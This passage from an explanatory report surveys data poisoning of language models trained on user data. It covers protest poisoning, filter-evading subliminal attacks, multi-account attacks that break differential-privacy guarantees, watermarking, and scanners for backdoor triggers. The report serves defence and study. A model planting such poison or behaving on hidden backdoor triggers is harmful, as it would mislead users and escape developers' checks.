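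| Model | No poison | Attacker only types prompts | Attacker writes prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.84% | 2.96% | 6.48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.31% | 2.50% | 2.77% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 1.85% | 2.75% | 4.47% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.38% | 3.49% | 8.44% |

The middle column is the best guide to a chatbot that trains on its own conversations, because its users can't write the replies. Poisoning helped the attacker only slightly in that setting. The last column applies to projects that accept finished transcripts from volunteers. The attacker also had an advantage there, because the poisoned examples used questions from the same dataset as the victims' questions.

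The attacker recovered more questions with more attempts, reaching 19.3% from the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model at an average of 1,000 attempts per topic. The questions were standard mathematics problems, so the study doesn't show how often the method would recover someone's medical history. On a separate set of general and financial questions, poisoning made the two Qwen models leak less on most measures.

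Developers can greatly reduce this kind of leak by training the model to predict only replies, not users' prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the poisoned result from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% without poison. This method wouldn't protect a secret that the assistant repeats in its reply.

If a user opts out before sharing a secret, none of these attacks can recover it from later models unless an exception applies or someone else contributes a copy. Users who don't opt out are probably not much worse off as a result, since the fraction of questions that leaked hardly changed with the size of the dataset.

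### Poisoning as a protest

Some people want to poison training data because they don't trust opt-outs or don't have one. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's and Meta's documents described no clear way to opt out of training on chats. People who publish on the open web have to rely on crawlers to obey robots.txt.

Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, is the best-known example. It makes small changes to an artist's images so that an image generator trained on them learns to confuse one subject with another. The aim is to make unauthorised training costly enough that companies would prefer to pay for images. Its developers' experiments showed the effect on image generators, but did not show that it works on language models or has damaged a commercial product.

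Poison Fountain targets language models and has a more hostile aim. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project is meant to sabotage companies' models by tricking their crawlers into collecting harmful data. It supplies a stream of poisoned text and asks website owners to serve it to crawlers. According to a source quoted by The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies.

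Readers in *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion, disagreed about the project's purpose. One saw it as a way to make companies pay for data, since those that bought it would get real data and those that took it would get poisoned data. Another replied that this isn't mentioned on the project's website, which describes AI itself as the threat. If the second reader is right, a better opt-out wouldn't satisfy the people behind the project.

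The January coverage doesn't include any measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a model. Futurism says only that it could in theory cause serious trouble at a large enough scale. Supporters have cited the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, but that finding concerned a backdoor. General damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. For poisoned text to make up 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, protesters would need to get 5.9 billion tokens past the filters, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If many websites serve the same text, developers can remove most of it as duplicates.

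Programmers have considered similar tactics. In *How to make sure that no AI model is training*, a thread on the forum of the app catalogue F-Droid, someone asks how to publish open-source code without companies training on it. Another member sees no reliable protection, and a third suggests adding wrong or dangerous code that human readers would recognise and the finished program would never run.

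Others in the thread object that this would take as much poison as real code and cause more trouble for the project's reviewers than for crawlers. The member who proposed it replies that models sometimes depend on a single post for an unusual subject. That is a fair point, but the bad answers would most likely reach people who ask about that subject, including the programmer's own users.

The strongest objection to protest poisoning in general is that it can't be aimed only at the company, because the company's customers use the model. One example in the F-Droid thread would delete the files on a computer if it ran. A developer who finds such code also can't tell whether a protester or a criminal wrote it, and has good reason to block both.

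A less harmful idea in the same thread is to state in a project's description that the code is poisoned. Cautious model developers might then leave the code out of their training data, whether or not the warning is true. The warning could also put off people who want to use the code.

Owners who mainly want evidence that a company used their data can mark it instead. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way to alter text so that a language model trained on it learns a secret sequence that never appears in the text. The owner can later test a model for the sequence. This wouldn't stop a company from training on the data, but it could give the owner grounds for a complaint without making the model worse for everyone else. The researchers haven't yet established how well the mark survives post-training.

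## Screening contributions and limiting each contributor's effect

A developer can screen contributions before training, limit how many come from each account, and then train in a way that restricts what the model learns from any one person. The steps that take the least work should come first, so that the developer doesn't analyse 200 copies of the same conversation. Screening catches crude poison well but can miss carefully hidden poison, so the limits on each account matter even when the data looks clean.

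### Removing duplicates

Removing exact and near-exact copies stops an attacker from increasing the effect of one poisoned conversation by submitting it through many accounts. It also makes the model less likely to memorise an honest user's access key. But it does little against poison reworded many times, such as the false rule that Hu and colleagues wrote in 50 styles.

Screening and limiting contributions can remove a lot of honest data. Removing duplicates discarded three-quarters of Olmo 3's filtered web documents. Most of the discarded text is redundant, but repetition can also be informative. For example, if 200 programmers independently make the same correction, it is probably right.

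Before deleting duplicate conversations, the developer should record which accounts sent them. If twenty-five new accounts submit the same unusual conversation, they are probably fake, but the developer can't see that pattern if only one copy is left and the other senders weren't recorded.

### Scanning for secrets and vulnerable code

Secret scanners detect strings with a recognisable format, such as access keys and card numbers. They miss secrets without one, such as a password that looks like an ordinary word or a diagnosis mentioned in passing. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers extracted working credentials and 54 real email addresses from code-completion tools. Scanning for secrets removes little of honest contributors' data if the developer replaces each secret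 with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the session.

Scanning for vulnerable code can discard useful data. To get cleaner output, Improta and colleagues removed about 5% of their Python functions, some of which were probably harmless. A scanner may also reject a session in which a programmer finds a flaw and fixes it, because the flawed version is still in the transcript. Keeping only the final code would avoid that problem but lose the correction, which may be the most useful part. Attackers can get past these scanners by putting insecure code in comments or disguising it.

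### Flagging outliers

The next step is to look for items that differ from the rest. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two general filters on a public dataset containing a standard backdoor. One looked for words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The other had a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, identify suspicious themes in a sample and then remove every item that matched them. Both filters caught every example that contained the trigger.

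The filters also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. If they made errors at the same rates on the invented assistant's 10 million sessions, the developer would lose 360,000 to 780,000 honest sessions to remove 250 poisoned ones. Reviewing flagged sessions by hand would save many of the honest ones, but few companies could review that many.

Outlier filters catch poisoned data only if it looks unusual, and Draganov and colleagues designed an attack in which it doesn't. They built on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In that work, a model with a preference for owls generated strings of random numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to depend on shared starting parameters.

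The new attack works across model families. Draganov and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answer questions from a public dataset of 52,000 examples, with instructions to be brief and to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed answers that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, but models fine-tuned on them often named the target as their favourite.

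The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, whose size is undisclosed. Each figure is the share of answers that named the target when the researchers asked 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite country, leader or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

| Target | Random 10% of data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
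|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filter in the third column used information about the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the answers, but it still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Four methods that look for unusual patterns in numerical representations of the text also failed. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets. The researchers suspect that language models link subtle wording patterns to particular subjects, and that some of these patterns survive paraphrasing. They didn't test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

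This is strong evidence against relying on filters, but the attack would be hard for an ordinary user to carry out. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean data for Gemma 3, the result depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker who supplies one session in 40,000 therefore has little chance of success. Chatbot users also don't write the assistant's replies. Developers who fine-tune on a whole dataset from an untrusted source face a greater danger.

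### Rewriting what remains

A developer can have a trusted model rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones to delete. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model each training example, along with similar harmless examples from a trusted collection, and asked it to write a safe version. They then fine-tuned four models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor.

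Without a defence, an average of 74.6% of prompts containing a trigger produced a harmful answer. Rewriting reduced this to 30.7%, or 40.2% if the rewriter didn't see the harmless examples.

The harmless examples made an even bigger difference when the poison had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0%, measured with one answer per request. Compliance was 33.4% after rewriting with the harmless examples, compared with 73.3% after ordinary paraphrasing.

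Rewriting works best when the text contains something recognisably strange or harmful. A rewriter designed to preserve meaning will also preserve a plausible false claim, as Graf and colleagues found with the brand claims they planted.

The measured drawbacks were modest. In one test, rewriting the data increased the total time, including fine-tuning and testing, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting a separate, clean dataset didn't lower any of the four models' average scores on seven general tests. But those tests don't show how rewriting would affect contributed code. A rewriting model that wasn't trained on an obscure library might replace a correct but unfamiliar command with a familiar one that doesn't work. Developers should flag suspicious items before rewriting them, and keep the originals, because rewriting removes quirks of style that could link fake accounts to each other.

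### Weighing contributors by their record

One strange label may be a mistake, but a contributor who submits many deserves less trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a 128-million-parameter classifier to recognise unsafe messages, with about 20 simulated users each labelling roughly ten messages. Half the users were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels in the main test.

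The most successful method split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. The researchers repeated this for every part. They then discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the disagreeing labels from other users.

| What the researchers removed | Error, no trolls | Error, trolls who reverse labels | Error, trolls who call disguised abuse safe |
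|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All bad labels, using the right answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Considering users and individual labels together worked much better than considering either alone. When all the users were honest, the method raised the error by only one percentage point. But when there were trolls, only 54% of the labels it discarded were wrong.

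The last group of trolls defeated every version of the method. They submitted only abusive messages, worded to avoid obvious signs of abuse, and labelled them all safe. Removing suspicious contributions made the classifier worse than leaving them in. An attacker could cause similar trouble by contributing useful sessions for months before adding a few poisoned ones.

Weighting contributors also puts newcomers and experts at a disadvantage. New accounts have no record, and the 40 users of the obscure library may disagree with a model because they have knowledge it lacks. A developer can reduce the harm by giving new accounts a low weight instead of none, and by having someone who knows the subject check disagreements.

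### Capping what each account supplies

Capping the number of items each account can contribute limits an attacker even if the developer can't recognise poison. With a cap of ten, an attacker needs 25 accounts to submit 250 items.

A cap on each person's contributions can leave most people's data intact, because a few people often supply much of the data. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 240,173 emails from Enron, an American energy company. The median sender had two emails in the training set, and one sender had 5,049. A cap of ten emails per sender would leave most senders unaffected but remove more than 99% of that one sender's emails.

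Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, using different caps on the number of emails per sender. Raising the cap from two to five lowered the model's perplexity from 23.0 to 19.9 (lower is better), but raising it to ten lowered perplexity only slightly more, to 19.5.

The developer also has to decide which items to keep. In private training runs on the emails, keeping each sender's longest messages gave slightly better results than choosing at random. But an attacker could exploit this predictable rule by making poisoned items longer, so random selection is safer for data from strangers.

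Lowering the cap eventually hurts honest users more than attackers. If the invented assistant cut its cap from ten sessions to two, it would lose 8 million honest sessions, while the attacker would need 125 accounts instead of 25. Making accounts harder to create might work better. The developer could also train only on accounts that have existed for several months or have paid for a subscription, but it would then get less data from new users and from people who can't afford to pay.

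A cap also depends on knowing which items came from the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that this requires a stable identifier, such as a user ID or a pseudonym derived from one, which creates its own privacy risk.

### How user-level differential privacy works

User-level differential privacy limits a contributor's effect during training itself. Consider two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes everything a certain user contributed. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on D, which varies because training involves randomness. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that rhyme when they see "quillow". Training satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

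Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one user can change the probabilities, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

Chua and colleagues describe a training method that provides this guarantee.

1. *Sample some users.* The program picks a random batch of users and a few items from each. For each user, it calculates the average change to the model's parameters that those items call for.
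2. *Clip each user's change.* If the change is larger than a fixed limit, *C*, the program scales it down to *C*. With a limit of 1, a change of size 0.4 stays as it is, but an attacker's change of size 8 shrinks to 1.
3. *Add noise.* The program adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. It then divides the result by the number of users in the batch and updates the model.
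4. *Track the budget.* Every update reveals a little about the users. An accounting method calculates the total privacy cost, so the developer can choose the amount of noise and the length of training to stay within the chosen ε.

Clipping limits how far one account can push the model in a single update, and the noise helps hide whether it pushed at all.

### Why fake accounts break the guarantee

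The guarantee covers one account. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives the standard bound for a group of *k*, in which ε becomes *k*ε and δ becomes

δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose ε is 2, δ is 0.00001, and training without the attacker would have a 0.1% chance of producing a model with an unwanted behaviour. One account can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, which gives an upper limit of 0.74%. Ten accounts could multiply it by e^20, or about 485 million, and the δ term grows to about 760. The resulting bound is far above 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

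This bound assumes the worst case. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a tighter rule for training that meets a stricter definition based on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The table's last column uses that rule, with the noise set to give roughly the same ε and δ for one account.

| Accounts | Standard multiplier | Highest chance under the standard bound | Highest chance under the Gaussian rule |
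|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 2,981 | No limit | 14% |
| 10 | 485 million | No limit | 97% |

The tighter rule gives useful protection against three or four accounts but very little against ten. To keep the standard multiplier at 7.4 for ten accounts, the developer would need an ε of 0.2 per account, which requires much more noise.

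In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) express the limit as the minimum number of items an attacker must change. Suppose the attacker measures how far the model is from the desired result and wants to reduce that distance by a factor of τ. When δ is 0, the attacker must change at least ln(τ) / ε items. A hundredfold reduction requires changing at least three items when ε is 2 and at least 47 when ε is 0.1.

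These are minimums, and a real attack may need many more items. The attacks Ma and colleagues designed didn't come close to the theoretical limit in experiments on simple classifiers and regression models. So although ten fake accounts remove the useful guarantee, they won't necessarily poison the model.

### Protection per document and per user

A published ε means little unless the developer also says how much data the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is 2, but the guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything one person wrote.

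If someone's writing fills ten sequences, the standard bound allows a multiplier of e^20, the same as for ten fake accounts. VaultGemma's training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately, so seven copies of a document that fits in one sequence would have a multiplier of e^14, or about 1.2 million. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would fill about 410 sequences, so VaultGemma's guarantee offers no meaningful protection against them.

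The model still did well on a practical privacy test. Google ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million samples of the model's training data and found no exact or approximate reproductions. All the earlier Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

User-level protection also has gaps. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that related records make it harder to account for privacy in text. If a colleague pastes your document into their own account, your guarantee doesn't cover that copy. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warn that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone breaks into the server, so it wouldn't have prevented a leak like that of the ChatGPT images.

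### The cost in model quality

VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. On most of the tests, it scored closer to GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
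| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | — |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used an older training recipe than Gemma 3.

Differential privacy usually harms performance less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the model has already learned most of what it knows. It still makes the model worse at learning rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics too recent for its pretraining data. The source articles supported 32.9% of the model's claims about those topics before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The strictest setting, an ε of 8, therefore appears to have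 eliminated the benefit of training on the articles.

The privately trained models made up claims in place of facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. Private models often had lower perplexity while making more false statements, so a developer who measures only perplexity could underestimate how much private training reduces factual accuracy.

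Protecting whole users can reduce model quality more. Chua and colleagues found that, with a cap of ten emails per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at an ε of 8 and 35.2 at an ε of 1. On a collection of book summaries, where the guarantee covered each book, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 and 27.3 at the same ε values. The loss therefore depends heavily on the data, and GPT-2 is too small and old to show how much quality a current assistant would lose.

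JetBrains reports a much smaller loss for code completion, but with a weaker privacy guarantee. Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned the company's 4-billion-parameter Mellum model on JetBrains' own Kotlin code, not on customers' data. The score for how closely completions matched the real code rose from 69.3 before fine-tuning to 75.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8 with differential privacy. An attack meant to identify which code was in the training set scored 0.901 against the ordinary model and 0.606 against the private one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

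The private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million. The private model's high quality is therefore impressive, but the difference in training may explain some of the improvement in privacy. Its ε was about 30 per example, which allows a multiplier of about 10 trillion. That may be useful in practice against someone trying to identify training data, but it gives no guarantee against poisoning, even by a single example.

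### When limits silence honest minorities

A system that ignores small groups of unusual contributors will also ignore honest ones. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using the kind of collective Hardt and colleagues described, whose members add a shared mark to their data.

In their theory, a larger group moves the model toward its goal faster. More noise pushes the model away from that goal, although larger training batches reduce this effect. Solanki and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on CVs, images and bank records, with ε between 1 and 15. As the theory predicts, groups needed a larger share of the data to succeed when ε was lower, which means more noise. The CV classifier was DistilBERT, with about 66 million parameters, and none of the models generated text, so these group sizes don't carry over to chatbots.

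The researchers also worry that companies could use privacy as an excuse to resist collective action, though they found no specific evidence of this. In their tests, adding enough noise to block a large group also made the company's own model much less accurate. Members of a collective may want some differential privacy themselves, because it makes participants harder to identify.

The objection is strongest against noise, outlier filters and trust scores, which all work against people whose data is rare and so could disadvantage the 40 users of the obscure library. NIST similarly warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. A cap is fairer because it gives each of the 40 users the same allowance as everyone else. A developer that wants to train with strong differential privacy but still support the library can check the library's public documentation and add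 it in a separate training stage without noise.

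## Recording where data came from and testing the trained model

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the developer may not find out until a model misbehaves. The developer then needs to know which data caused the problem, who supplied it and what else that person contributed. The answers depend on provenance, the record of where each item came from, who supplied it, when, and on what terms. The developer has to record most of this when the data arrives, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

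### The record for one coding session

Suppose a programmer uses the invented assistant on 3 March to fix a slow search function, with training switched on. The assistant's developer might store the following.

| Field | Entry for this session | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Coding agent, personal plan, a pseudonym for the account | Finding other sessions from the same account |
| Time of collection | 3 March, 14:10 | Spotting sessions that arrived in a suspicious burst |
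| Content hash | A fingerprint of the session as it arrived | Detecting later changes |
| Licence and terms | Consumer terms, February version; the code's own open-source licence | Knowing which promises apply |
| Consent state | On at collection, on again at the 2 April check | Leaving out people who have opted out |
| Transformations | 4 March: access key replaced; 9 March: text rewritten by a model | Getting from the training text back to the original |
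| Use | Fine-tuning run of 2 April | Knowing which models learned from it |

On 20 April the programmer switches training off. The April run has finished, but the developer has to check the setting again before the next one in May. The developer must leave the session out of the May run under a promise like Anthropic's, which covers earlier chats, but may still use it under one like OpenAI's, which exempts only new conversations. If the record held only the setting on 3 March and not the terms, the developer couldn't tell which rule applied.

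The licence needs its own entry because the programmer may consent to sharing code that someone else owns. For example, the agent may have read a colleague's files or a library with its own licence terms.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry. The session above would therefore have three linked versions: the original, the one without the key and the rewritten one. The agencies also want developers to keep the entries in a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can secretly alter the history. They accept that developers may sometimes need to delete old material. A developer could delete the session's text and add an entry recording when it was deleted, which would preserve the history without the conversation.

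### What a hash or signature proves

A hash changes if even one character of the data does. If the session has the same hash on 2 April as on 3 March, nobody changed the session in between, provided that nobody could also replace the stored hash. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the data, because only the holder of a secret key could have produced the signature.

Hashes and signatures don't show that the data is benign. If an attacker submits a poisoned session, the developer hashes and signs the poisoned data, which then passes every later hash and signature check. These measures mainly protect against people who tamper with stored data, such as a rogue employee. They do little against someone with an ordinary account who poisons the data before the developer receives it. The NSA and its partners similarly note that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's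 origin and edits, help establish whether the file is authentic but not whether its content is true.

### What official guidance asks for

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of their advice also applies to developers. They say that user feedback needs the same security as other training data, and that the developer should retest the model whenever new data or feedback goes into it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

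Experiments suggest that some of the agencies' advice has limits. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues later found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened a backdoor in fine-tuning. The agencies also advise developers to discard downloads that fail a hash check, which would have removed most of the surviving images in the old dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked. They advise organisations not to use ordinary web pages for now if they can't vet them.

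The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, mostly provides shared vocabulary. It distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from targeted poisoning and backdoors. This matters when a developer decides whether to add clean data.

OWASP recommends listing a model's data and components in a machine-readable "bill of materials", keeping old versions of datasets so that changes are visible, and hiring testers to attack the model. It also suggests storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it. The model could still look it up, and the developer could correct or delete it without retraining.

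The EU asks model providers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the model's identity, the types of data, the overall size of the training data and links to earlier versions of the summary. It also includes the two yes-or-no questions about user data that Anthropic and OpenAI answered. The law is meant to help people enforce copyright and other rights. Users can learn from a summary that a company trains on chats, but not whether it trained on theirs.

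### Tracing an answer back to its source

Anyone can search a training set that its developer has published. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the institute's training data, and displays the documents that contain them. If an assistant recommends a strange command for an obscure library, a match might lead to the forum post that first suggested it.

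A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have given the same answer without any one of them. The tool can also miss the real cause. Hu and colleagues planted their false rule in 50 styles of prose, so an agent can follow the rule without repeating a long passage from any of the documents. The influence methods that Yu and colleagues tested don't need matching words, but they also became much less reliable when many documents stated the same fact.

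Most commercial training data is private, so only the company can run such a search. With good provenance records, it could trace a matching passage to the account that supplied it and then find that account's other contributions. Outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. The usual method, membership inference, checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. *Winter Soldier* cites research in which such tests did little better than chance on large language models.

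### Marking data to prove its use

*Winter Soldier* offers owners a stronger test if they prepare their data before publishing it. The owner picks a random prompt and a random response and keeps both secret. The owner then uses their own model to create text that should change another model's parameters in nearly the same way as training on the secret pair would. If a developer trains a model on that text, the model learns to give the secret response to the secret prompt.

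The owner doesn't need the model to write the whole response, only to rank its tokens among the likeliest ones. In the experiments the vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being in an untouched model's top 20. For a five-token response, the chance that all five are there is

(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 0.00000000000000001

or about one in 90 quadrillion. The calculation works for any model that never saw the marked text, because the owner chose the response at random.

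The researchers trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with marked text making up 0.003% of the tokens. They tested the largest model on four secrets, and the probability that an unmarked model would do as well was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A membership test on 1,000 ordinary training samples gave a probability of 0.025, weak evidence by comparison.

The smallest model ranked 20% of the secret tokens among its top 20 predictions, compared with 80% for the middle model and 100% for the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't change these figures. But the clean text resembled the original training data, so this was a milder test than post-training.

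The method is a form of poisoning, and as with other poisoning, its effect depends more on the amount of marked text than on that text's share of the training data. When the researchers doubled the clean data for the 360-million-parameter model and kept the amount of marked text constant, the model's score on one secret stayed at 25%. Doubling the clean data again lowered the score only to 20%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the technique to plant biases or vulnerabilities. Because the marked text shares no sequence of words with the secret, a tool that searches for matching passages wouldn't find the source of the behaviour.

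For now, a careful developer could easily remove the marks because they are gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected every sample. The method also needs a lot of text for one person, since 0.003% of the largest model's 10 billion training tokens is 300,000 tokens. The probabilities are exact only if the owner knows which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer uses. The owner also needs access to the model's most likely tokens, which ordinary chat windows don't show. The method therefore suits someone who publishes a large dataset much better than someone who chats with an assistant.

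### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on routine tests because those tests seldom include the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the scores of matching clean models. On one of the four, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scores moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, and those that made the model negative raised it. A developer could watch for such changes between versions, but the researchers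 compared each backdoored model with an otherwise identical clean one. Between a developer's versions, a legitimate change in the training data could also move the score.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

A backdoored model may have memorised the poisoned examples that created its backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), a Microsoft study, describes a scanner that uses this memorisation to search for triggers. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. These often include pieces of the poisoned examples. The scanner picks out strings that recur and checks how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner then adds the ten best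 candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether the model misbehaves.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data made a model less likely to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. An attacker who fine-tunes the model could also train it to respond only to the exact trigger.

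Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner's last step also needs a way to score the bad behaviour, and the study used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code. The most important limitation for user data is that the test models learned their backdoors in concentrated fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining corpus might leave less for the scanner to recover.

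Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search, in which the tester knows what behaviour to look for. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked each entry by how often it produced that behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results show how well a tester could recognise a trigger already on the list, not how often one would find it.

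Many harmless tokens also looked like triggers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a high compliance rate could simply reflect weak safety training. The team removed most of these false positives by measuring how each token affected the connection between the model's parameters and its refusals. They still found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. One kind had no trigger word and made the model respond negatively whenever a certain person came up.

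### Looking for the planted behaviour

Other methods look for the response instead of the trigger. BAIT appends a possible first token of a planted response to many different prompts and checks whether the model always continues in the same way. BAIT's developers report in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that it won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors.

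BAIT works badly on code because code is repetitive even when nobody has poisoned the model. For instance, once a program starts listing the months, almost any model will continue the list. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CodeScan, which looks for a repeated code structure and then asks another language model whether that structure is vulnerable. CodeScan can recognise the same flaw under different variable names. The tester only needs to be able to query the model, but has to choose a type of flaw and supply prompts where it might appear. The experiments covered three types, so they don't show whether CodeScan would find others.

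*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a test that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The tester trains a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. The tester then gives both models thousands of new prompts and looks for the topics on which their internal activity differs most.

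One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but they produced the largest difference of the 518 groups of prompts. A tester could have started there and found the trigger by experimenting. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary topic resembles it.

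The output is a ranking, and even a clean model has a topic that ranks first, so a person still has to investigate. Unlike an outside auditor, a developer checking its own update can use the version from before the new user data as the clean model, provided that version wasn't already poisoned.

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
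| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | About 4 billion and 8 billion | 5 of 6 | — |
| CodeScan | 7 billion | 84 of 84, with the right flaw identified in 81 | 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%) |
| BAIT, on CodeScan's models | 7 billion | Varied widely by type of flaw | 19 of 27 clean models (70.4%) |
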